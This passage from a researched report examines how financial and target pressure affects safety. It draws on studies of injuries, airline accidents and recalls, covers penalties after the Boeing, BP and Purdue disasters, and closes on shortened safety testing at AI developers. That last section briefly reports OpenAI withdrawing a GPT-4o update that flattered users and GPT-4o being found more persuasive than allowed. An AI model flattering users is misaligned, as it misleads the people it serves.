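| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Firms with large debts due within a year | 11.9 percent more injuries after a loss | The two groups differed, and their injury rates were already moving differently |
| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Oil companies' other workplaces | 8.4 percent fewer injuries after a gain | Only 19 oil companies |

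None of these tests is convincing alone. When Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within the same industry, even the tax holiday result remained statistically significant in one version of the calculation but not in another. But the three events affected largely different firms and all the results are in the same direction, so hidden differences between firms are unlikely to explain them all.

They also found that a firm's market value was 6.1 percent lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher, which implies a cost of roughly $99,000 per injury. They warn readers to treat this estimate with caution. If it is roughly right, owners eventually pay for much of the harm, and a firm that saves cash by neglecting safety may not save money in the long run.

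An earlier study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found instead that firms with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the study used a small sample and counted violations instead of injuries. A firm could save money on training and supervision without breaking any rule that an inspector would notice.

A more serious limit is that most workplace injuries are sprains, cuts and falls, while explosions and blowouts are too rare for most statistical studies to reveal much about them. Cohn and Wardlaw mention a more relevant study, in which Nie and Zhao found more deaths at Chinese coal mining firms with more debt. Airlines provide better evidence because governments record every serious accident.

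### Airlines that earn less

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. She modeled each airline's expected number of accidents as its number of flights multiplied by an accident rate. The rate depended on the airline's operating margin (operating profit as a share of sales) in the previous year and on conditions such as flight length. A margin from the same year as the accidents would be misleading, because an accident reduces profits in the year it happens.

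Rose found that an airline whose margin was one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher had 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. At the rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate was imprecise and only narrowly distinguishable from chance. But when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, the effect became larger and more certain. This is good evidence that the link doesn't exist simply because some airlines have managers who are good at both profits and safety.

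The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines and absent among the largest. Rose suggests that the FAA may supervise large airlines more tightly, or that large airlines may find it easier to raise money. She got a similar result for incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident. A one-point increase in a small airline's margin went with a 4 to 8 percent drop in reported incidents. Among the largest airlines, higher profits went with more reported incidents, which is hard to interpret because careful airlines may report more of them.

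Cohn and Wardlaw also cite Phillips and Sertsios (2013), who found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals. Mishandled bags are far more common than crashes, so they give researchers much more data, but they are only a proxy for safety. Punctuality is a worse proxy, because delaying a flight to fix a fault makes passengers safer.

The pattern extends to the safety of other products. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that firms with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more severe recalls. To separate cause from correlation, the researchers used two events that cut the cash flow of whole industries, much as Cohn and Wardlaw used the credit crisis.

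Recalls are an imperfect measure of product safety because a company often has some say over whether to recall a product. A firm short of money might put off an expensive recall, in which case the link between debt and dangerous products would be stronger than it appears in recall data.

### Scarcity and target pressure

These studies mostly concern scarcity, meaning that a firm has too little cash to pay for safety work. Scarcity does not describe the three disasters well. Boeing was spending billions of dollars on share buybacks, and BP could easily have afforded to stop work on its well for a day. Their staff were under target pressure, meaning pressure to meet a target such as a delivery date, a budget or a sales quota, which can be strong even at a rich firm.

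Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel report in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that firms that exactly met or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts had an injury rate about 12 percent higher than other firms. Their study is the best known on pressure to meet financial targets. Missing a forecast can sharply lower a listed company's share price. eBay's fell 22 percent when its profit for the last quarter of 2004 came in a penny a share below the forecast.

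UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a study of 868 firms between 2002 and 2011. The researchers compared firms that beat a forecast by no more than two cents a share, because these were the most likely to have strained to get there, with other firms. The median workplace in the first group had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, against 3.69 in the others. After allowing for other factors, the researchers estimated the difference at 5 to 15 percent.

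Caskey and Ozel had no equivalent of the tax holiday, so they looked for signs of how the pressure might cause injuries. Injuries at the suspect firms were higher where each worker produced more and where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. The link was weaker where injuries cost the firm more or where somebody monitored safety. Among suspect firms, injury rates were more than 6 percent lower at workplaces with a strong union presence. They were also lower in states with expensive workers' compensation insurance and at firms that relied on government contracts, which firms can lose over a poor safety record.

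If a rush of orders explained some of this by raising output, injuries and profits together, firms that beat their forecasts easily should have had the most injuries, but they did not. Caskey and Ozel may have underestimated the effect, because their comparison group also includes firms that narrowly missed a forecast and had probably strained just as hard to meet it.

Even so, the effect is modest. If pressure raises the injury rate by 12 percent, then 100 of every 112 injuries at firms under pressure would have happened anyway. The effect could be much larger at a few firms than the average, but these figures don't show that pressure caused any particular accident.

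Peter Madsen examined whether pressure to meet profit targets affected safety at 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. He compared each airline's profits with a goal based on its own recent performance, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its goal, and about 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent it was above or below. The same pattern appeared in 5,829 less serious incidents.

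Airlines far below their goals did not have the most accidents, so scarcity was probably not the main danger. Madsen thinks people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realizing it. He doubts that anyone consciously decides, "let's cut back on our safety expenditures." His explanation fits a drift toward risk better than deliberate calculation, although we cannot tell from accident statistics what people were thinking.

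Madsen's results don't necessarily contradict Rose's. She measured how profitable an airline was, and he measured how far its profits were from their usual level. An airline that has lost money for years may be close to its own low target. But Rose's results suggest that the FAA should pay more attention to smaller, unprofitable airlines, while Madsen's suggest that it should look at airlines that are about to reach their targets.

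### What happens when the pressure changes

Private equity buyouts help to distinguish scarcity from target pressure. A private equity firm usually borrows heavily to buy a company, leaving the company with much more debt. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found a large and lasting fall in injury rates after buyouts of listed US companies, and fewer safety violations. Injury rates fell by between 11 and 15 percent, according to Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. This suggests that debt is not the only thing that affects safety.

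In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues reported that injuries fell after buyouts of listed companies but not after buyouts of companies that were already private. They linked the improvement to relief from the stock market's pressure for short-term results. This supports Caskey and Ozel's account, since a company without listed shares has no quarterly forecast to meet. It also means that more debt does not always make a workplace more dangerous, although two of the three researchers had linked higher debt to more injuries in earlier work.

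Another possible reason is that the new owners plan to sell. Companies where injuries fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, so buyers may value a good safety record. Workers afraid of losing their jobs might also report fewer injuries, but the fall in injury rates was not linked to job cuts. *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health*, a study of 56,000 Dutch workers, found no evidence that buyouts harmed workers' health, although the workers lost income and jobs.

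A firm that breaks the terms of a loan is often short of cash, and its lender can then demand that it cut costs. The working paper *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety got worse after lenders gained this kind of control.

Financial scrutiny can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, especially where unions are weak. Managers at these firms were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts' forecasts may push managers to cut corners, while analysts' questions make the results harder to hide. UCLA Anderson Review describes a related 2023 study in which injury rates were 10 percent higher at firms targeted by short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

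### Why flying became safer on thin profits

Flying became much safer despite financial pressure on airlines. Rose's estimates imply that, for comparable flights, the accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year between 1957 and 1986, or by nearly nine-tenths in total. Between 1981 and 1986, the large airlines in Rose's sample had an average operating margin of 2.3 percent, and the small ones lost money.

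A one-standard-deviation drop in margin therefore set an airline's safety back by roughly one year of the industry's progress. An airline in a financially bad year in 1986 was still, on average, much safer than one in a good year in 1976. This doesn't contradict Rose's finding about profits, because she compared airlines after allowing for changes that affected all of them. Financial pressure can make an airline less safe than its rivals while the whole industry improves.

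Rose found no increase in accident risk in her data after the US government stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978. She describes critics' fear that the industry's good safety record had depended on those controls. They expected price competition to force airlines to save money, possibly on maintenance, which passengers cannot see.

In *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) used more years of data and found instead that accidents per departure had been rising since 1978. The disagreement may depend partly on what counts as an accident. The official US figures that Madsen used include everything from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting an aircraft, so minor accidents could become more common while crashes become rarer. The risk of dying was very low by then. Madsen cites an estimate that someone who flew within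 the United States every day would, on average, go 36,000 years before a fatal crash.

Better technology probably explains much of the improvement. Aircraft and air traffic control improved for every airline, including the financially weak ones. Spending on efficiency sometimes improves safety too, because a modern jet bought to save fuel is also a safer aircraft.

Airlines also have stronger commercial reasons to avoid accidents than most firms. A crash is public at once, and insurers can respond by raising premiums, employees by demanding higher wages and passengers by buying fewer tickets. Rose points out that these incentives work only to the extent that outsiders can judge an airline's safety before an accident, which is difficult.

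The FAA may also have limited how far airlines could cut. Either those limits or easier borrowing in bad years would explain why profits did not affect accidents at the largest airlines, but Rose's data cannot separate the two explanations.

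## Did penalties and new rules restore safety after these disasters?

Governments punished the companies behind all three disasters and tightened the rules for their industries, with mixed results. Three years after Boeing settled a criminal charge over the 737 MAX, a panel came off one of the planes in flight because Boeing's workers had left out four bolts. Purdue committed further crimes after its first conviction. Offshore drilling in the United States has not had another Deepwater Horizon, but such blowouts are so rare that this is only weak evidence that the new rules work.

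### The law on certifying aircraft

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave before letting the manufacturer certify a critical or novel feature, according to the House Transportation Committee Democrats' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act Summary* (2020). That would cover Boeing's assumption that pilots could cope with a false MCAS activation. But Boeing had presented MCAS as a small addition to an existing system, and the new rule helps only if the FAA learns that a feature is critical or novel. Since 2022, the FAA has also had to approve each new Boeing employee who will act on the agency's behalf.

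The act also required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and reducing hazards. According to *Division V*, from Senator Cantwell's office, these must include a confidential way for employees to report problems. The FAA's rule took effect in May 2024 and gives Boeing until 2027 to comply, more than six years after Congress passed the act.

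Boeing already had a voluntary system, and Congress ordered a panel of experts to examine it. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and published its conclusions in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety. Boeing had reorganized the unit that does the FAA's checks, which gave managers fewer chances to punish its members, but managers could still do so through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

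### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug came off a three-month-old 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. One flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. The sociologist John Downer judged in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that the accident would probably have killed someone if the nearest seats had been occupied.

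The US National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton. Workers opened the plug in September 2023 to repair rivets, and somebody closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing's procedures called for a written record whenever workers undid an approved installation. That record would have led to an inspection of the plug, but nobody wrote one.

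Boeing and the FAA both knew that workers struggled with this procedure. Boeing had revised the instructions 11 times in ten years, and they had come up in 16 compliance cases since 2018. The FAA accepted each of Boeing's corrections, although the problem kept returning. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton, none of which mentioned these instructions. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's records and audit planning were not good enough to identify repeated failures.

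In 2022, Boeing set out to restore production to its level before the crashes, and it hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. It did not assess the risks of a less experienced workforce. Its review of whether it was ready to build more aircraft covered matters that could delay production, such as the supply of parts and workers, but not hazards that might cause an accident.

The production target therefore probably contributed to the accident, although there is no good evidence that anyone rushed this job. Most of the workers who mentioned pressure to investigators thought it was a normal part of meeting deadlines. The NTSB had planned a wider survey but canceled it after a seven-week strike, because the answers would no longer have reflected conditions when workers built the aircraft. It concluded that it could not assess whether pressure had contributed.

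Downer argues that outsiders can never fully police aviation safety, because it depends on judgments such as whether a new design is only a "light modification" of an old one. This argument fits MCAS better than the door plug accident, where a rule already required the record that would have led to an inspection. Better enforcement of that rule could have prevented the accident.

### The criminal case against Boeing

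In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA but, under a deferred prosecution agreement, agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company improved its compliance. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and a criminal fine of only $243.6 million. The door plug came off two days before the agreement expired.

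Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea. After President Trump took office, the Justice Department stopped asking for a guilty plea and in May 2025 offered to drop the case. In return, Boeing would pay a second fine of $243.6 million, put $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families and spend $455 million on safety and compliance, according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

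Judge O'Connor dismissed the criminal charge against Boeing in November 2025 because he believed he had no power to refuse, although he thought the company's deal with prosecutors "fails to secure the necessary accountability." WTOP's *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors had argued a jury might acquit Boeing. Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 families supported the deal. Dozens of others appealed and lost in March 2026, and the court refused in May to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

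Shareholders have also struggled to hold Boeing responsible. In July 2026, an appeals court ruled that investors who accused the company of putting profit before safety could not sue as a class (Reuters, *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*, 2026). A Delaware court later dismissed a suit against Boeing's directors and officers (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

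Larger fines might not have changed much. Boeing's two criminal fines total $487 million, while the company had estimated the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. Managers already had a strong financial reason to avoid a crash, but it didn't influence them enough, probably because most of them did not expect one.

### The limit on production

After the door-plug accident, the FAA's most direct response to production pressure was to limit Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. Boeing could no longer earn more by building faster than that, and it had to satisfy FAA inspectors before it could expand production.

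The FAA's fines were tiny compared with Boeing's profit on the MAX. In September 2025, the agency proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included interfering with the independence of safety officials. Moody's estimates of Boeing's profit per MAX imply that the fine equaled about a quarter of the profit on one aircraft, while permission to build four more a month was worth $48 million to $60 million a month.

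Boeing now forbids moving an aircraft to the next position on the Renton line until workers have finished certain tasks, unless it has assessed the risk and planned how to reduce it. New members of the door team must perform each task ten times under supervision. Boeing has also designed a plug that would stay in place without its bolts, but the design still needed certification in May 2025.

In October 2025, the FAA let Boeing build 42 Max aircraft a month, and in May 2026 it approved 47, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, said Renton could not reach 57 a month "with our current safety and quality processes," so Boeing would add a line at another factory. Boeing is letting its safety procedures limit its output, which is a good sign. But Ortberg hopes to build 63 a month one day, compared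 with just over 50 before the crashes.

It is too early to tell whether the changes at Renton will last, because Boeing is again trying to expand production quickly, as it was in 2022. By September 2026, it was taking longer than planned to reach a steady 737 MAX output of 47 a month because it could not make wings fast enough, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. In late October, it was aiming for 52 a month in 2027, as CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reports. The FAA has given itself until as late as March 2028 to finish improving its oversight of Boeing's factories.

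The redesign of MCAS does seem to have worked. News reports in 2026 still count only two fatal MAX crashes.

### New rules for offshore drilling

The Interior Department began breaking up the Minerals Management Service within weeks of the Deepwater Horizon blowout. By October 2011, separate agencies collected oil revenue, sold leases and enforced safety rules. This removed a conflict of interest, because the safety agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), no longer had a reason to protect the government's income. But the split did not supply the engineers the old agency had lacked, and in 2016 GAO reported that BSEE's reorganization had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

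The department also filled some of the gaps in its rules. From October 2010, companies drilling from floating rigs like the Deepwater Horizon had to run negative pressure tests, which the old rules had not mentioned. They also had to adopt safety management systems, with a procedure for assessing the risks of any change to a plan. BP's team had made most of its risky decisions without such an assessment. In 2013, the department added independent audits and gave every worker the right to stop a dangerous job.

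Regulators did not issue rules on the blowout preventer and other well equipment until 2016. The Trump administration relaxed them in 2019 but kept most of the provisions. The outside engineers who check the equipment no longer needed government approval. Officials estimated that the changes would save companies more than $1 billion over ten years, but any added risk of a blowout was much harder to estimate. The Biden administration restored some of the requirements in 2023.

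BP paid far more than Boeing. It pleaded guilty in 2012 to the manslaughter of the eleven workers and agreed to pay $4 billion. In 2016, a judge approved a civil settlement of $20.8 billion with the federal government and five states. By 2018, BP put its total costs, including the cleanup and compensation, at more than $65 billion, over 400 times what it had spent on the well. But no individual went to prison for the blowout. Prosecutors charged BP's two well site leaders with manslaughter but later dropped those charges. One leader pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanor and received probation, and a jury acquitted the other of a similar charge.

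It is hard to know how much the penalties and new rules have helped. If a disaster of this size would have happened about once every 30 years under the old rules, there would still have been a 60 percent chance of getting through the next 15 years without one. Smaller accidents have continued. In July 2013, for example, a gas well in shallower water blew out and set fire to the rig, although all 44 workers escaped.

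### The opioid settlements

Purdue is the clearest evidence that a penalty can fail to deter a company. Purdue and three of its executives paid $634.5 million in 2007, but in 2020 the company admitted to crimes that had begun in 2007. A federal court sentenced Purdue for those crimes in April 2026 and imposed a $5.5 billion judgment, according to KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect*. Under the 2020 plea agreement, the government expected to collect only $225 million of this, which left more of the bankrupt company's money for its other creditors.

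Purdue and the Sackler family's main settlement took effect on May 1, 2026. They will pay $7.4 billion, mostly to state and local governments for treating and preventing addiction. A 2021 plan would have cost the family $4.3 billion and protected them from further lawsuits, but a district court threw it out that December. The family then raised its offer to between $5.5 billion and $6 billion, but the Supreme Court rejected that version in 2024 because the plan barred lawsuits by people who had not consented. Under the new plan, the family paid about $1.5 billion at once and owes another $1.4 billion by May 2029, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today*, 2026).

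The Sackler family's share of the settlement is about $6.5 billion over 15 years. The Supreme Court noted that they had taken about $11 billion out of Purdue in the decade before the bankruptcy, although much of that went on taxes. The family may well remain very rich after these payments. In October 2026, a judge refused to stop the sale of Richard Sackler's mansion, which will raise money for the settlement (Colliander, 2026, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*). Finance News Network's *Purdue Pharma Re-emerges as Nonprofit Entity* reports that the plan sets aside $865 million for individual victims, some of whom are frustrated by the obstacles to payment.

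The settlement also changed the incentives that had driven Purdue's marketing. A foundation now owns the successor company, Knoa Pharma. Knoa may not advertise opioids, lobby or base anyone's pay on opioid sales, according to *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma* (New York Attorney General's Office). An independent monitor checks that it complies. These terms seem more likely to work than another fine, because Knoa's staff have much less to gain from selling more opioids.

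McKinsey agreed in December 2024 to pay $650 million under a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, after earlier settlements of nearly $1 billion, according to Claims Journal. It is no longer allowed to advise anyone on controlled drugs. The partner who deleted his Purdue files pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice and received a six-month prison sentence.

No owner, executive or employee of Purdue has gone to prison over its two guilty pleas. Ed Bisch, whose son died after an overdose of OxyContin, told The Public's Radio that companies treat fines "as a cost of doing business." Paul Pelletier, a former prosecutor who worked on an investigation of Purdue, compared the fines to speeding tickets. The Justice Department replied that charges against individuals depend on whether it can prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Proving guilt would have been difficult because of how Purdue divided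 information between its sales managers and its lawyers.

Prosecutors can sometimes win convictions against executives. In 2019, a jury convicted John Kapoor, the founder of the drug company Insys, and four of his executives of conspiring to bribe doctors to prescribe a fentanyl spray. It is unclear whether the convictions deterred other companies, because most were already retreating from opioid marketing by then.

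Opioid prescribing in the United States fell from about 255 million prescriptions in 2012 to 142 million in 2020, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The largest settlements came too late to have caused the decline. Stricter medical guidelines, pharmacy checks and state prescription databases probably mattered more. Overdose deaths kept rising for years after prescribing fell because illegal fentanyl had replaced prescription drugs as the main cause.

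### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster wanted oil companies to police one another, as operators of US nuclear plants do. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because its leaders feared that another accident at any plant could shut down every plant.

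About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant. They watch people work, identify weaknesses and grade the plant from 1 to 5. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. A manager who neglects safety therefore faces embarrassment and higher insurance costs long before an accident. This partly corrects the imbalance in feedback that Dekker described, in which managers can see savings but not lost safety.

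In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits INPO with transforming the industry, but his account also shows that INPO depended on the government regulator. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company to replace its leaders, and the top two executives left.

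In 1980, reactors typically had several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s they averaged fewer than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit. But the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and because every plant joined INPO, there is no comparison group to separate the two effects. Outsiders also can't check INPO's inspections, because it keeps the reports confidential.

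For years, most nuclear plants belonged to utilities that could pass their costs on to customers, so their early improvement does not show how peer inspection works under commercial pressure. Around 2000, many utilities sold their reactors to companies that charged market prices for electricity. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures. This is encouraging, but a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owners have an unusually strong financial reason to maintain it well.

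Peer inspection also missed a serious hazard at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The regulator had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until February 2002. The regulator's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company the cost had strongly influenced that decision.

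The oil industry set up its own Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but placed it within the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying group. The commission had warned against this because it doubted that a lobbyist could also be a credible safety inspector. Oil companies also have less reason to police one another, since they compete for leases and a blowout does not threaten all their wells equally.

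### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an approach instruction and their airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but few pilots trusted the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report errors and hazards to NASA, whose analysts remove the names and send out warnings about urgent dangers. The FAA waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The system has collected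 more than two million reports.

People trust the reporting system enough to use it, but its effect on accidents is much harder to measure. Reports are voluntary, so an increase may mean that there are more hazards or that people are more willing to report them. Flying also became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. The best evidence that the system helps is individual cases in which a report led someone to correct a confusing chart or procedure.

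The system is also weak when the problem lies with a manufacturer or regulator. In November 2018, after the first MAX crash, one airline captain reported that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient." The FAA did not ground the aircraft until after the second crash, four months later. The confidential reporting that the 2020 act requires has a different weakness, because manufacturers will run it themselves. The people the expert panel interviewed at Boeing already doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

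### Investigators who do not regulate

Regulators who investigate an accident may have to find fault with their own work. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the successor to the Minerals Management Service, which had regulated offshore drilling, jointly led one of the official investigations. In aviation, Congress avoided this conflict by making the NTSB fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot make rules or fine anyone. Manufacturers and airlines help gather the facts, but NTSB staff write the analysis.

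The door-plug investigation illustrates the benefit. The NTSB named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause and made 11 new recommendations to the FAA and 8 to Boeing. An agency that had accepted all of Boeing's corrections would have found it harder to write that report. But every US airline operates under the same arrangement, so, as with INPO, nobody can measure how many accidents it has prevented.

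The FAA can also reject the NTSB's advice. In 2011, the NTSB asked it to require better oxygen mask training because pilots had trouble talking to each other while wearing the masks. The FAA issued guidance but decided in 2013 not to require the training. When the door plug blew out in 2024, the pilots could not hear each other after taking off their masks because they had no hands-on practice in switching their microphones back.

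## Has financial pressure shortened safety work at AI developers?

Before an AI developer releases a model, its staff test whether the model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. They add safeguards and test again. This can take months, and rivals may release better models in the meantime. In 2024 and 2025, people who tested models for OpenAI complained that the company gave them too little time. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their work for safety reasons, though usually after something had gone wrong.

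### The pressure to release new models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts for the first time in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) reports that its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. About 80 percent of this came from customers who pay by usage and can cut their spending quickly. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of revenue in the latest quarter. Anthropic therefore has to keep releasing new models.

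Anthropic's costs are harder to change. Since late 2025, it has committed to spend at least $417 billion on chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) puts the total at up to $807 billion, including contracts that Anthropic could cancel. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals.

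Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but about 90 percent of it was an accounting revaluation of convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. If an investor lends $1 billion on these terms and the shares it can claim become worth $3 billion, accounting rules count the extra $2 billion as a loss, although the company has paid nobody. Anthropic's rising value produced $72.4 billion of such charges, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Its operating loss, the gap between its revenue and the cost of running the business, was $693 million.

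OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, loses far more on its operations. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was preparing in June 2026 to list its shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called a 2026 listing "ill-advised," and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI now plans to list in 2027.

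Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is short of cash yet. Anthropic had about $132 billion at the end of June and raised more in November, while OpenAI had over $100 billion at the end of September. The pressure they face is closer to the pressure to meet targets at Boeing and BP than to a shortage of money, because investors value them for growth they have not yet achieved.

### How long OpenAI tested its models

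In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never given the team its promised share. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, had left a few weeks earlier because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly.

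Almost any researcher would like more computing power, but Leike's complaint is more significant because OpenAI had promised a specific amount. Computing power is also among an AI developer's largest costs, and the products that earn money need it too. The broken promise is therefore better evidence of financial pressure than a general complaint about culture would be.

The resignations came within days of OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests required by OpenAI's safety framework into about a week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the newspaper. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing group said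 it had completed all the tests but should not work that way again.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that an analysis after the launch found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's standards allowed. In its published assessment, OpenAI rated the risk from persuasion as medium, low enough for release. If the Journal's sources were right, a few more weeks of testing might have led to a different decision.

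In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the work. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a model that reasons step by step. One person testing o3 called this "a recipe for disaster." Another, who had worked on GPT-4, said testers had discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

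OpenAI did not deny that testing took less time, but said it had made the process more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The newspaper's sources also complained that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. The company replied that the versions were basically identical.

Automation could explain a large part of the reduction. A computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight, and people once did much of that work by hand. But prepared questions reveal only dangers that somebody has already thought of. The tester's remark about GPT-4 suggests that people needed time to explore the model before they knew what to ask, and automation probably helps least with that exploration.

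The comparison between six months and one week also exaggerates the change. GPT-4 was a larger advance on its predecessor than o3 was, and OpenAI used part of those six months to make it safer as well as to test it. In December 2024, OpenAI had invited outside researchers to apply to test an early version of o3, so some may have had much longer than a week.

Still, as with the greasing intervals at Alaska Airlines, each OpenAI launch without serious harm could make a short test look sufficient, whether or not it was. After GPT-4o, a tester said the company should not repeat such a rush, but a year later some testers reported having even less time. No disaster followed either launch, though in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

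There is less evidence about why OpenAI cut the time. The Financial Times's sources blamed pressure to release models before competitors did, and the date of the GPT-4o launch suggests the same. But nobody has published a document like the BP email that objected to ten hours of work on centralizers. The accounts come mostly from anonymous staff, and staff who are satisfied with a test are less likely to talk to reporters. Competition probably shortened testing at OpenAI, but how much danger this added is much less certain.

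Google drew related criticism when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later, although it had promised such reports for its major models. Google called the first release experimental and said it had tested the model. The late report does not prove that Google shortened its testing, but it meant the public was using the model before outsiders could examine the results.

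### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

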